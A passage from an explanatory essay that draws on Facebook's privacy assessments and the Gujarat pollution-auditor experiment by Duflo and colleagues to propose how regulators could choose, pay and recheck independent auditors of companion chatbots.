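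Protiviti had a different task from PwC and had to gather its own evidence, so its harsher report does not mean that Facebook's privacy protection had deteriorated since PwC's last assessment. A regulator that tightens chatbot audits should likewise expect more bad results at first, and should explain this to the public before the results appear.

The FTC, the Justice Department and Facebook's board received the full report. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reported that the public version was so heavily redacted that readers could not learn what the gaps were or even how many documents Protiviti had examined. The FTC and Facebook, now called Meta, later disagreed about compliance. In a mostly redacted reply to the FTC's preliminary findings, Meta (2024) insisted that it had more than met every requirement for its privacy programme. The stricter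 assessments were clearly more candid, but outsiders can't tell whether they protected users better.

### An experiment with 473 factories

The evidence from Gujarat is much stronger because the researchers had a comparison group and measured pollution themselves. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and studied 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat.

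Under the usual system, an auditor visited a plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules required auditors to have qualifications and renew their certificates every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to lose their certificates for false reports. But the plant chose the auditor and negotiated the price. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently saved money by skipping some of the measurements.

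The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
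- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant:

score = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

They averaged the scores for water and air separately, then took the mean of the two. A negative result meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

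### More honest reports, less pollution

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the usual system to judge how well it worked. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit and 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. In the repeat readings, 59% were over the limit and 19% were just below it.

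Across all pollutants, auditors in the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this to about 5%. Reports from the reformed system still showed more plants just below the particle limit than the repeat readings did, so some auditors were still understating some readings.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and those firms reported more truthfully at plants that did not choose or pay them. The reform is therefore unlikely to have worked merely by attracting more honest auditors.

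About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution again. Plants in the reformed system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the comparison group. The reduction came mainly from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution did not change significantly. The estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

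The worst polluters improved most, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because truthful reports changed behaviour where plants had reason to fear the consequences, and the regulator treated extreme violations much more severely. Closure warnings and orders to cut off electricity made up less than 10% of its actions against plants that exceeded the limit by less than half, but over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit.

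Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts of the reform as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, suggest that accuracy bonuses and rechecks helped. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, and auditors in the usual system became more accurate after someone had recently rechecked one of their clients. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could accept higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody checked their work, and checks would achieve less if a reputation for leniency still brought in customers.

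The researchers roughly estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they caution that the benefit estimate rests on strong assumptions. Two years was too short to find out whether the people repeating the readings would eventually collude with the auditors.

### Applying the reform to chatbots

The finding about incentives probably applies to chatbot audits too. Gujarat's rules on qualifications, rotation and false reporting were much like those in California and the EU, but did not stop auditors from pleasing the companies that hired them. Recent US history gives little reason to rely on reputation alone, as Duflo and colleagues point out, although a large accounting firm has more reputation to lose than a small audit business in Surat.

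But changing who pays would not have solved Facebook's problem. There is no evidence that PwC invented results. An assessor assigned at random and paid from a pool could have checked Facebook against the same nine statements and reached the same conclusion. A chatbot regulator needs to set the auditor's questions as well as protect the auditor's independence.

Repeat checks are harder for chatbots than for chimney emissions. In Gujarat, the second team measured the same pollutants in the same places by a standard method, and compared the readings with a numerical limit. Emissions vary from day to day, so the repeat readings did not match the first ones exactly, but everyone agreed on the units. A chatbot can change completely in ten days, its answers vary even when it hasn't changed, and clinicians often disagree about which answers are harmful.

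A regulator could reduce these problems by making the operator keep the audited version available, with the same hidden instructions, filters and memory settings. A second team could then run new conversations with the same simulated users and rubric. It would still have to allow for chance. If a chatbot truly fails in 5% of conversations and each team runs 1,000, their results will usually differ by less than about two percentage points:

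1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.019

An auditor who reported 4% when the second team found 5% might therefore be honest. But over 20 such audits, the average difference should normally stay within about 0.4 points, so an auditor who was consistently a full point too low would stand out. These figures assume that the conversations are independent, and a test that reused a few profiles would need wider margins. Bonuses and penalties should depend on an auditor's record over many audits rather than on a single disagreement.

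If the two teams' results matched perfectly, that would show only that the auditor had applied the test honestly. If the rubric overlooked emotional dependence, both teams would miss it. Accuracy bonuses might make this worse by encouraging simple tests that a second team can easily reproduce. Discharged waste pollutes a river directly, but a chatbot's worst effects may be on a user's sleep or friendships, which test conversations cannot measure.

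Random assignment also works best in a large market, such as Gujarat's, which had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. Only a few companies run the most popular chatbots, and few outsiders are both qualified to test them and have never worked for any of those companies. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client. A regulator could assign an auditor to a chatbot operator for two audits and then choose a different auditor.

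### Proposals for choosing and paying AI auditors

Gray recommends that the FTC hire and direct privacy assessors while the company pays for them. US law restricts how agencies may use money that Congress has not given them, but Gray argues that this would not prevent a company from paying for an assessor as part of a remedy. Some FTC orders already give the agency part of this control. Under its order against Herbalife, a marketing company, the FTC must approve the auditor's work plan and budget, and it can dismiss the auditor. In a case against Upromise, a college savings service, the FTC gained the right to approve the scope and design of the assessment in advance. A chatbot regulator with that right could require, before an audit began, that it include long test conversations.

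Miles Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. He and his colleagues thought there was too little evidence to recommend any particular way of paying auditors. Gujarat's pollution audits are some evidence for paying them from a central pool, as long as someone other than the company also assigns the auditor and checks the work.

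Their proposed board to inspect AI audits would address another weakness in Facebook's assessments. Gray notes that in 2011 the US accounting oversight board published serious criticisms of more than a third of the PwC financial audits it had examined, including that auditors relied too much on what managers said. Gray found no sign that the accountants' professional body checked privacy attestations in the same way.

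A regulator could also repeat the Gujarat experiment with chatbots. It could choose the auditors for a random half of the companion apps due for an audit, pay those auditors from a levy on all operators, and have a second team retest a sample of apps from both halves. A fair comparison would require enough apps, so California could not easily do this before 2032, when its revenue exemption for smaller operators ends.
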